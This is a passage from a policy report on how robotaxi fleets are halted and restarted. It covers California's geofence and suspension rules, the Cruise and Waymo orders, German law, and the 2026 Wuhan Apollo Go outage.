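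Some press accounts of the letter do not match its text. Stumpf, in *'Public Trust Is Earned'*, writes that the agency would set up meetings with developers by the end of the year. The letter's deadline is "by month's end", meaning 31 July, but it is unclear whether the meetings had to take place by then or only be scheduled. News Anyway relays a report that the letter cited Waymo incidents in California and Texas, but the letter names no company or state. Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) concludes that Waymo, with driverless operations in 11 US cities, was the real target, which is a reasonable inference from the incidents that preceded the letter.

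The letter is credible evidence that vehicles fail to recognise emergency scenes, since NHTSA says it documented multiple instances. It gives no number, so it can't be used to calculate how often this happens per mile or per emergency. Morrison's remedy differs from California's. In the letter, he asked developers to fix the vehicles and did not call for geofences or overrides. Better detection would make stop orders less necessary, but until developers achieve it, someone at the scene must be able to stop a vehicle that has missed the flares.

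The evidence from San Francisco four days earlier is more about congestion than emergency scenes. The fireworks on 4 July drew more than 100,000 people to the waterfront, and Waymo vehicles got stuck in the gridlock. According to News Anyway, they blocked travel lanes and trapped city shuttles carrying thousands of people trying to leave. Waymo told KQED that some of its vehicles had to be towed because their batteries had run out in the traffic (*'Waymo' Coordination Needed*, 2026).

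The geofence power had existed for three days. Live in the Future, a little-known website, reports that nobody used it that night and suggests this was because it was untested. Other sources do not confirm this, and there is no evidence of any use since. Two other explanations are more convincing. An agency that asked for a connection on 1 July could not have insisted on one before about mid-August, because the company had 30 business days to provide the information. Fireworks on a public holiday are also hardly an "unexpected occurrence". Officials could perhaps have issued a geofence once the trapped shuttles became an emergency, but by then the vehicles could not have left.

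As with an announced demonstration, a standing limit would have suited the event better. A condition keeping most automated vehicles away from the waterfront from the afternoon onwards could have prevented much of the problem, but a company would have had to be willing to accept it, or a state authority willing to impose it.

### What followed the gridlock

A few weeks after the NHTSA letter, Mayor Daniel Lurie wrote to California's transportation secretary, Toks Omishakin. He asked the state to make robotaxi companies pass four tests before they operate at scale, which News Anyway summarises as follows:

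- clear disabled vehicles quickly from active lanes
- reroute vehicles dynamically during emergencies
- share operational data with local agencies in real time
- prove through testing that their systems can cope with major surges in traffic and demand

The data requirement would help officials at the scene the most, because a commander could see which vehicles were still inside a geofence. The surge test is the hardest to carry out because a company cannot stage a crowd of 100,000 people. It would have to combine simulation with control-room drills, and the state would need to decide how large a surge to assume. Lurie's summary was "Prove it before you deploy it". He wrote to the state because he has little legal authority over the vehicles.

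Waymo replied through Business Insider that it appreciated the mayor's input and had successfully supported some of the city's biggest events, including World Cup games. In its reply, it promised to keep working with the city's agencies but did not say whether it would accept the four tests. News Anyway, citing Politico, reported that Waymo temporarily withdrew its cars from San Francisco's freeways after 4 July because of concerns about their performance.

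On 28 July, Representative Kevin Mullin, whose district covers parts of San Francisco and San Mateo County, announced the AV Emergency Response Coordination Act. The federal bill covers emergency hotlines and training for first responders, and the mayor and the fire chief support it, according to KQED and The Voice of San Francisco (2026). California already regulates both areas, so the bill would matter most in states with weaker rules.

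On 14 August, without waiting for the four tests, the California Public Utilities Commission (2026) approved Waymo's updated passenger safety plan and, with it, an extension of driverless service to more parts of Northern and Southern California. Waymo had applied in January, months before the gridlock. In September, San Diego's city council called for more safeguards around robotaxis (Trevellyan, 2026).

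The new Californian act on remote staffing, described above, adds the financial penalty that the geofence rules lack. *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* (Moon, 2026) reports that companies will face fines if their vehicles block first responders for more than 30 minutes. The 40-minute ambulance delay during the blackout would have exceeded this threshold, but blocking a fire engine for 25 minutes would not. Until the act takes effect in July 2028, the DMV has to rely on its powers over permits. It used them on 17 November 2026 to order Waymo off the state's freeways because of an "imminent hazard". *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (KTVU, 2026) links the order to construction zones.

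### Texas and Germany

Texas also tightened its rules in 2026 after robotaxis had blocked first responders. According to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026), the new rules require licensing, emergency response plans and stronger oversight of fleets. California also requires a response plan, but sets fixed times for answering calls and directing the fleet. Plans can differ in strictness, so cities in Texas should check whether each company's plan sets times they can measure.

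Austin officials expected a geofence with a radius of 1,000 feet (about 300 metres), but the actual one was "significantly smaller", according to the Austin Chronicle. Halving the radius cuts the protected area to a quarter. California's statute does not prevent this misunderstanding, since an address or a junction is enough to identify the location. Officials should state a radius or name the boundary streets, and the company should send back a map of the area it has closed.

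In Germany, the police communicate with a driverless vehicle mainly by giving directions that it can recognise itself or by calling its technical supervisor. The provisions of the Road Traffic Act and the ordinance described above set no time limit for answering such a call and contain no equivalent of the emergency geofence. For a shuttle on one fixed route, a telephone number is probably enough. In a city with several hundred driverless taxis from three companies, a dispatcher would have to call each company and describe the same streets each time. German cities could agree on a common message with their operators before fleets reach that size, and an authority could make its use a condition of approving an operating area.

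### Who should decide

The dispute over these powers is whether officials at the scene or the company should make the final decision. Local officials can see the fire, the injured person and the fire engine that has to get through. They also answer to the public, whereas a company has a commercial interest in keeping its vehicles in service. Human drivers must already obey them, and Morrison points out that drivers who impede emergency crews risk fines and even jail. An official's order is most valuable when the driving system has misread the scene, because the company may not know anything is wrong.

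The company has information that the official lacks, such as where all its vehicles are and which have passengers or a defect. It may also know that a vehicle has just hit something, and an officer who orders that vehicle out of the way could repeat the Cruise crash. Companies also have reason to fear geofences that are too large, last too long or come from someone impersonating a dispatcher. If every patrol officer can close any area for any period, a city could in effect ban the vehicles from a neighbourhood. The statute limits this risk by requiring an emergency and a reasonable estimate of its duration, but it gives the company no quick way to object. By contrast, a company can request a hearing when the DMV restricts its permit.

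Under California's compromise, the official decides where and for how long a restriction applies, and the company decides how its vehicles comply. This is the right division for a geofence, because the official can set one without understanding the vehicles, and the company can comply without understanding the fire. It works less well when an officer is facing a single vehicle, because what the company knows and what the officer sees may call for different actions.

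For that case, the German approach to restarting a vehicle is a better rule. Either the company or the officer should be able to stop the vehicle or keep it stationary without the other's consent, but both should have to agree that nobody is in danger before it moves. The company should therefore obey an officer's order to stop immediately and ask any questions afterwards. If the officer wants the vehicle moved, the supervisor should first ask whether anyone could be underneath it or in its path, and the officer should look, which takes perhaps 20 seconds. An officer who takes over by hand does not need the company's agreement, because the officer can then check the surroundings and no longer depends on the driving system.

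## Halting a whole fleet

A fleet halt stops many or all of an operator's vehicles, whereas police officers, firefighters and passengers mostly stop one vehicle or clear one area. It happens when the company pauses its own service, a regulator suspends the company's permission to operate, or a fault stops the vehicles unintentionally.

| | Company pause | Suspension by a regulator | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|
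| Who decides | The company, sometimes after talking to the city | The authority that granted the permit | Nobody |
| How fast it takes effect | Minutes for new bookings, longer for clearing the streets | At once in urgent cases, otherwise after a notice period | Seconds to minutes |
| Vehicles already on the road | The company chooses whether they finish their trips | The rules in California and Germany do not address trips under way | They stop wherever they are |
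| What it takes to resume | The company's own decision | The authority's decision | A repair, and often a decision by the company or an authority as well |

A company pause is therefore an order to stop on a large scale, while a suspension changes the standing limits.

### When a company pauses its own service

The best-documented pauses are Waymo's, and most of them were because of flooding or the risk of it. On 25 December 2025, days after the San Francisco blackout, Waymo stopped its Bay Area service because of a flash flood warning. Service had already resumed when KTVU's *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather* reported the pause.

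A longer and wider pause followed in May 2026. On 20 April, floodwater in San Antonio had swept an empty Waymo vehicle into a creek. A month later, vehicles in Atlanta drove into flooded streets, and one stalled with water near its headlights. AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026) reported that the company then paused service in Atlanta, Nashville, San Antonio, Houston, Dallas and Austin, citing the incidents and forecasts of more rain. FOX 4's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in Dallas* reported that the pause covered every street and highway in Texas. Waymo gave no end date and said only that it would resume once conditions were safe. Service returned to some of the six cities before others.

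Two Waymo pauses in November 2026 show how much timing matters. On Wednesday 18 November, Waymo announced a pause in the Bay Area in its app at around 11 a.m. By then, streets had flooded, one vehicle had blocked an intersection beside the Panhandle park, and another stood disabled on Bayshore Boulevard, according to CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding*. This pause lasted one day. For the next storm, the company spoke with the mayor's office for several days before it stopped service at 4 a.m. on Monday 23 November. Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026) reports that the company set no date for resuming and planned to return gradually as the weather improved.

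Stopping a fleet is much easier at 4 a.m. than at 11 a.m., because few people are travelling and most vehicles can stay in the depot. At 11 a.m. the company has to close the app to new bookings and also decide what to do with passengers already on board. Whether a trip should continue depends on why the company is pausing. If the route ahead runs through low-lying streets, the vehicle should set its passenger down on higher ground. If the route is dry, finishing the trip is safer than leaving someone on a kerb in a storm.

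In May 2026 Waymo also stopped freeway rides in San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami because its software handled construction zones badly, and in June it recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles for failing to recognise ramp closures and construction zones. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that by early November Waymo vehicles were driving on California's freeways again, and that three of them entered an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101. Another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280.

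A company can pause its fleet faster than any authority can, and it can limit the pause to one city or one type of road. It also decides when its own repair is good enough. Outsiders can judge whether a weather pause ended too soon because they can see when the rain stops, but they cannot see whether a software update has fixed a defect. In this case, the November incidents suggest that the update had not fixed it.

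### How California suspends a permit

California's deployment rules of April 2026 let the DMV act at two speeds. The ordinary route, in section 228.24(a), requires 30 days' written notice. The grounds include breaking the rules, submitting misleading information, ignoring a request for information, and posing an "unreasonable risk" of accident, death or injury. A company that wants a hearing before the order takes effect must request one within ten days of receiving the order. If the DMV has not decided by the effective date, it must postpone the order.

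Section 228.24(b) lets the DMV suspend, revoke or restrict a permit immediately. The main grounds are the following:

- the company has deployed automated functions that it did not disclose in its application
- it has misrepresented information about the safety of its driving system
- its vehicles are subject to an open federal recall of the driving system, in which case the suspension covers only those vehicles
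- deployment poses an "imminent hazard"

The company can request a hearing within five days, and the DMV must hold it within 21 days of the request. The order stays in force meanwhile. The hearing officer is the DMV's director or a staff member the director appoints, so at this stage the DMV reviews its own decision.

Whether a fleet may run for another month therefore depends on whether the danger is classed as an "unreasonable risk" or an "imminent hazard". Vehicles that block junctions only when the traffic lights fail might be an unreasonable risk, since the next blackout may be a year away, but vehicles that keep driving among construction workers are an imminent hazard, because the next shift starts that night.

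The DMV can also impose restrictions milder than a suspension. Under section 228.22, it can reduce the daily fleet in a given area, limit the permitted roads, weather conditions or hours, or require a test driver or support staff in the vehicle. That section's provision on immediate restrictions refers to hazards from "testing", which looks like a drafting error because the section is part of the rules for commercial deployment. Section 228.24(b) also covers restrictions and refers to deployment, so it is the safer basis for an urgent order.

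The rules don't cover what happens to a taxi that is carrying a passenger when the order arrives. Section 228.24(c) requires the company to cease "all further deployments" of the affected vehicles with the affected function switched on. A trip already under way might not count as a further deployment, but a company would be unwise to rely on that for long. The sensible reading is that the vehicle may drive to the next suitable place, drop off its passenger and wait there. A person may drive it back to the depot manually, since the ban applies only while the automated function is on.

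### The Cruise suspension of October 2023

The California DMV suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October 2023, 22 days after the crash in which a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian. The DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) for the commercial permit rests on two grounds: that the vehicles were not safe for the public's operation, because they might respond wrongly to an accident involving a pedestrian, and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. On 3 October, the day after the crash, Cruise showed officials a video that ended with the vehicle's first stop and, according to the order, did not disclose that the vehicle had moved again.

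The DMV learned of the second movement from another government agency, asked for the rest of the recording and received it on 13 October. It issued the suspension 11 days later. An "immediate" order binds the company as soon as the DMV issues it, but the DMV may first need weeks to gather the evidence, and during that time only the company can halt the fleet.

California DMV's second *Order of Suspension* (2023), issued the same day, covered the permit for testing without a driver. The vehicle in the crash was operating under the commercial permit, but the DMV reasoned that the test vehicles might behave in the same way. Without the second order, Cruise could have kept running driverless vehicles on the streets under its testing permit. Testing with a safety driver on board remained legal, according to California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023).

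The order required Cruise to stop all commercial operation of automated vehicles on public roads, with no exception for trips under way, and allowed police to impound any vehicle that ran under the suspended permit. It set no end date, and a California State Assembly paper with mileage figures up to November 2025 still describes Cruise as having lost both permits.

The first ground, that the vehicles are not safe for the public's operation, is no longer on the list of reasons for immediate action. Under the current rules the DMV would have to show an imminent hazard, which is somewhat harder, though a vehicle that may drive on with a person underneath would surely qualify. Misrepresentation is still a ground.

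The new restrictions allow a narrower response, and the DMV used one against Waymo after the November freeway incidents. The order, issued on 11 November 2026 and announced on the 17th, bars Waymo from driverless operation on freeways but not on city streets. Waymo may still test on freeways with a specialist behind the wheel, and it chose to restrict its freeway driving in other states too. A narrow restriction suits a weakness that appears on one type of road. It would not have helped in the Cruise case, because a pedestrian can end up under a vehicle on any street.

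### Powers in Germany and elsewhere

In Germany, the Federal Motor Transport Authority decides about the vehicle itself, and its decisions apply to every vehicle under the same operating permit. Section 6 of the ordinance from the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr requires the Authority to revoke the permit if there are unauthorised changes to the vehicle, the manufacturer no longer meets the requirements, declarations were false or data was withheld, or the vehicles no longer conform to the law. The Authority must also revoke it if operation may impair the safety and ease of traffic, or if danger to life and limb during operation "cannot be excluded". Taken literally, this last condition would ground every vehicle, since nobody can exclude all danger. The Authority will have to read it to mean a concrete danger that ordinary traffic does not pose.

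Suspension under section 6(2) is faster. If the Authority has good reason to believe that a ground for revocation exists, it can demand documents or have the vehicle presented for inspection, and it can suspend the permit until it has clarified the matter. Section 5(4) separately allows it to take necessary safety measures on a reasoned suspicion that vehicles do not meet the requirements. Section 6(5) then bans the vehicles from public roads. As in California, the text does not cover trips under way.

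An objection could delay a suspension in Germany, because it ordinarily postpones an administrative order unless the authority orders immediate enforcement. The Authority should therefore order immediate enforcement in the suspension letter. A gap in section 6(4) could also slow a suspension. It requires the Authority to inform the local authority responsible for the operating area about a revocation, but does not mention a suspension. The Authority should report both, because residents and police will call the local authority.

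A case like Cruise's would fit the German grounds only in part. The ordinance penalises a manufacturer for withholding data relevant to granting the permit, and showing an incomplete video after a crash does not clearly count as that, so the Authority would have to rely on the danger to people. It does have a strong right to information, because section 5(5) requires manufacturers to open their software and algorithms to it on request.

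By contrast, a federal recall in the United States is a duty to repair, and vehicles may keep running while the manufacturer prepares the remedy. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect must report it to NHTSA and remedy it, and the agency can order a recall if the manufacturer refuses. Waymo's flood recall of spring 2026 covered nearly 3,800 vehicles with fifth- or sixth-generation driving systems, yet AccuWeather reports that service continued normally outside the six paused cities. A recall can lead to a halt in California, where an open recall is one of the grounds for immediate suspension and companies must send the DMV their defect report on the day they file it with NHTSA.

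Great Britain and Japan also halt fleets through the permission to operate. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the British government can suspend or withdraw the authorisation a vehicle needs to count as self-driving. In Japan, the prefectural public safety commission that issues a driverless permit can suspend or revoke it. In both countries, the company still has to take its vehicles off the road, and how safely it does so depends on its own preparation.

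### The Wuhan outage

On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped on roads across Wuhan and could not move. Police received the first reports at 8:57 p.m. and sent officers out with transport officials and company staff, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A traffic police officer in a video cited by Reuters (2026) said at least 100 vehicles had stopped. Baidu had hundreds in the city, so the fault may not have affected all of them.

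Passengers had very different experiences. One told a Chinese newspaper that his car moved jerkily from the start, turned a corner and stopped. He read on the screen that he should stay inside with his belt fastened and that staff would arrive within five minutes. After ten minutes he pressed the emergency button, and an agent answered within seconds, blamed a network fault and let him get out. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), a Chinese trade site's report, repeats his account. According to 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026), an article on a large Chinese news portal, another passenger pressed the emergency button several times, but the system cut off each call. He rang customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered, then waited a long time for help. Some passengers were stranded for hours, according to Wang's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility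 at scale* (2026).

The doors opened throughout, but the officer in the video noted that some passengers hesitated to get out. Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026) notes that some cars stood in fast-moving traffic, so their hesitation is understandable. Police reported no injuries, but this was partly luck, since videos online appeared to show other drivers running into the back of stopped cars.

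Baidu had disclosed neither the cause nor the repairs by early September, according to FintecDaily. Police suspected a system failure, the agent on the emergency line mentioned the network, and 凤凰网 reported a fault in the cloud system, meaning the central servers that the vehicles depend on. An industry source quoted by the Chinese outlet The Paper thought that the vehicles had probably triggered a safety self-check. These explanations are compatible, since a server failure could have cut the vehicles off and the self-check could then have stopped each one, but this is a guess.

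| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 31 March | The vehicles stop; first reports reach police at 8:57 p.m. |
| 1 April | Police name a suspected system failure; customer service confirms that Apollo Go has stopped taking orders throughout Wuhan |
| April | Three national agencies meet officials from cities with robotaxis; regulators stop issuing new permits |
| Late June | The industry-wide safety review ends |
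| July | Permits resume gradually in some cities; residents film Apollo Go cars in Wuhan, some with safety drivers |
| Early August | Passengers can book again in three outlying districts of Wuhan |

It is unclear whether Baidu or the authorities decided on the halt in Wuhan. Customer service presented it as a pause by the company, while people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that operations were suspended during the local investigation.

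The national freeze barred companies from adding vehicles, starting new test projects or entering new cities, according to *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*, a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times. It did not halt any fleet already running. Regulators also told local governments to review their robotaxi services and monitor them more closely. Baidu's rivals Pony AI and WeRide said their services were running normally. China had already frozen approvals for several months from late 2024, after protests in Wuhan over taxi drivers' jobs.

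Regulators have since lifted the freeze in part. The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026), citing unnamed people, reports that permits were being issued again, with one for the company Momenta in Shenzhen among the first. In Wuhan, passengers in the economic development zone could complete trips by late summer, while some in Caidian district found that no car accepted their order.

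### Why stopping every vehicle at once is dangerous

How long a halted fleet blocks traffic depends heavily on where the vehicles stop, as well as on how quickly crews can move them. If 100 vehicles stop in their lanes, they become obstacles within minutes, and the company cannot clear them quickly. With ten field crews in the city, each needing half an hour to reach and move one vehicle, clearing all 100 would take five hours. If 80 of the vehicles had reached a kerb by themselves, clearing the other 20 would take one hour.

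A safety rule that works well for one vehicle can halt a whole fleet. German law requires a vehicle to enter the minimal risk state when it loses its link to the supervisor. That is the right response when one vehicle's antenna breaks, but if the control room's server fails, every vehicle in the fleet loses its link and makes the same manoeuvre at once. Operators need to plan separately for a control room failure, and authorities should ask them what the fleet would do in that case.

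**Staged stops** reduce the danger when the vehicles can still drive. The company first stops assigning trips, then parks empty vehicles, and then has occupied ones set down their passengers at the next suitable place. The price is that vehicles with a possible defect keep driving for a while. Let λ be the number of dangerous events per hour that the defect causes in one vehicle, t the average extra driving time, and q the probability that a vehicle stopped in its lane causes an equally serious event. If the parked vehicles pose no risk, a staged stop is better when

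λ × t < q

Suppose stopping a vehicle where it is has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a dangerous event. If the defect causes one dangerous event in 1,000 hours of driving, the company can take up to an hour on average to bring each vehicle in. If it causes one in ten hours, the limit is 36 seconds, and the vehicles should stop where they are. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a fleet manager needs to know how often the defect has occurred before choosing. The risk of stopping in place also rises with the speed of the road and the number of vehicles stopping close together, which favours stopping a large fleet in stages.

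A company can set **regional limits** on a halt, stopping vehicles only in the area that needs it, as Waymo did with the flooded cities. It can also build its systems so that a fault in one region stays there, for example by running separate servers for each part of a city and installing software updates in one district first. California requires companies to monitor their vehicles through a redundant communications network, but a second network doesn't help if both lead to the same failed server. Regional limits also don't protect against a defect in software that every vehicle runs. If a vehicle in one city has moved with a person underneath, the company should assume that vehicles elsewhere would do the same.

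**Two-person approval** means that one employee proposes a fleet halt and a second confirms it. This guards against accidental halts and against an intruder who has taken over one account. It also takes time, which a company may not have. During the San Francisco blackout, almost an hour passed between the surge in requests and the suspension of service, and requiring a second approval would probably not have shortened that delay. A reasonable compromise is to let any supervisor halt vehicles alone up to a set number and require a second person above it. If the second person does not answer within, say, 30 seconds, the software could stop new trips while the decision on a full halt remains open.

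Approval and staging in the control room apply only to orders that people give, so they would not have helped much in Wuhan if the vehicles stopped by themselves. Stops caused by a fault have to be staged in the vehicle. A vehicle that loses contact while its sensors and software still work could drive on to the next place where it can stand without blocking a lane, and stop at once only if it detects a fault in itself. A strict time limit and a reduced speed would limit the risk while nobody outside can stop it.

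### Who decides that the fleet may restart

A company that pauses its own fleet decides alone when to resume. Waymo's stated conditions for resuming are general, such as safe weather or a forecast that looks clear. It agreed on the timing of its November pause with San Francisco but did not have to ask the city before resuming. This is adequate for rain, but after a software defect, someone other than the manager responsible for the service should approve the restart, because that manager loses money every day the vehicles are idle.

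After a suspension, the regulator decides when the fleet may operate again. In California, the company must submit data on how it has dealt with the deficiencies, and the DMV must lift the suspension once it is satisfied. The rules set no deadline for that review, and they are inconsistent about the standard. One sentence in section 228.24(c) refers to verifying that the company "has described" its remedy, while the next refers to whether the company has in fact remedied the problem. The second standard should govern, because describing a repair is much easier than making one. In the Waymo freeway case, the DMV specifically wants evidence that the vehicles can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

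The DMV's deputy director for policy signed the two orders against Cruise, and the form for requesting reinstatement had a space for the manufacturer's signature. The current rules require a signature under penalty of perjury on the plans and reports in a permit application, but the sections on lifting an order do not repeat this requirement. The DMV could require the same signature on restart evidence, and has good reason to after the video of 3 October 2023.

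In Germany a suspension ends when the Federal Motor Transport Authority has resolved its suspicion, and a revoked permit requires a new application. Under section 4(5) of the ordinance, the Authority must consent to any change made to a vehicle after approval, including a software repair, before the vehicle is used. This applies even if the company halted the fleet itself. A vehicle that entered the minimal risk state also cannot move off until the technical supervisor has investigated it.

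A fleet's return to service can be staged, as the stop can. Baidu's cars reappeared in Wuhan with some safety drivers on board before passengers could book them, and service resumed in outlying districts with simpler traffic before the city centre. This was cautious, but without a published cause, passengers and other cities cannot judge whether the same fault could stop the fleet again. An authority that lifts a halt should publish at least the cause, the remedy and the name of the office that approved the restart.
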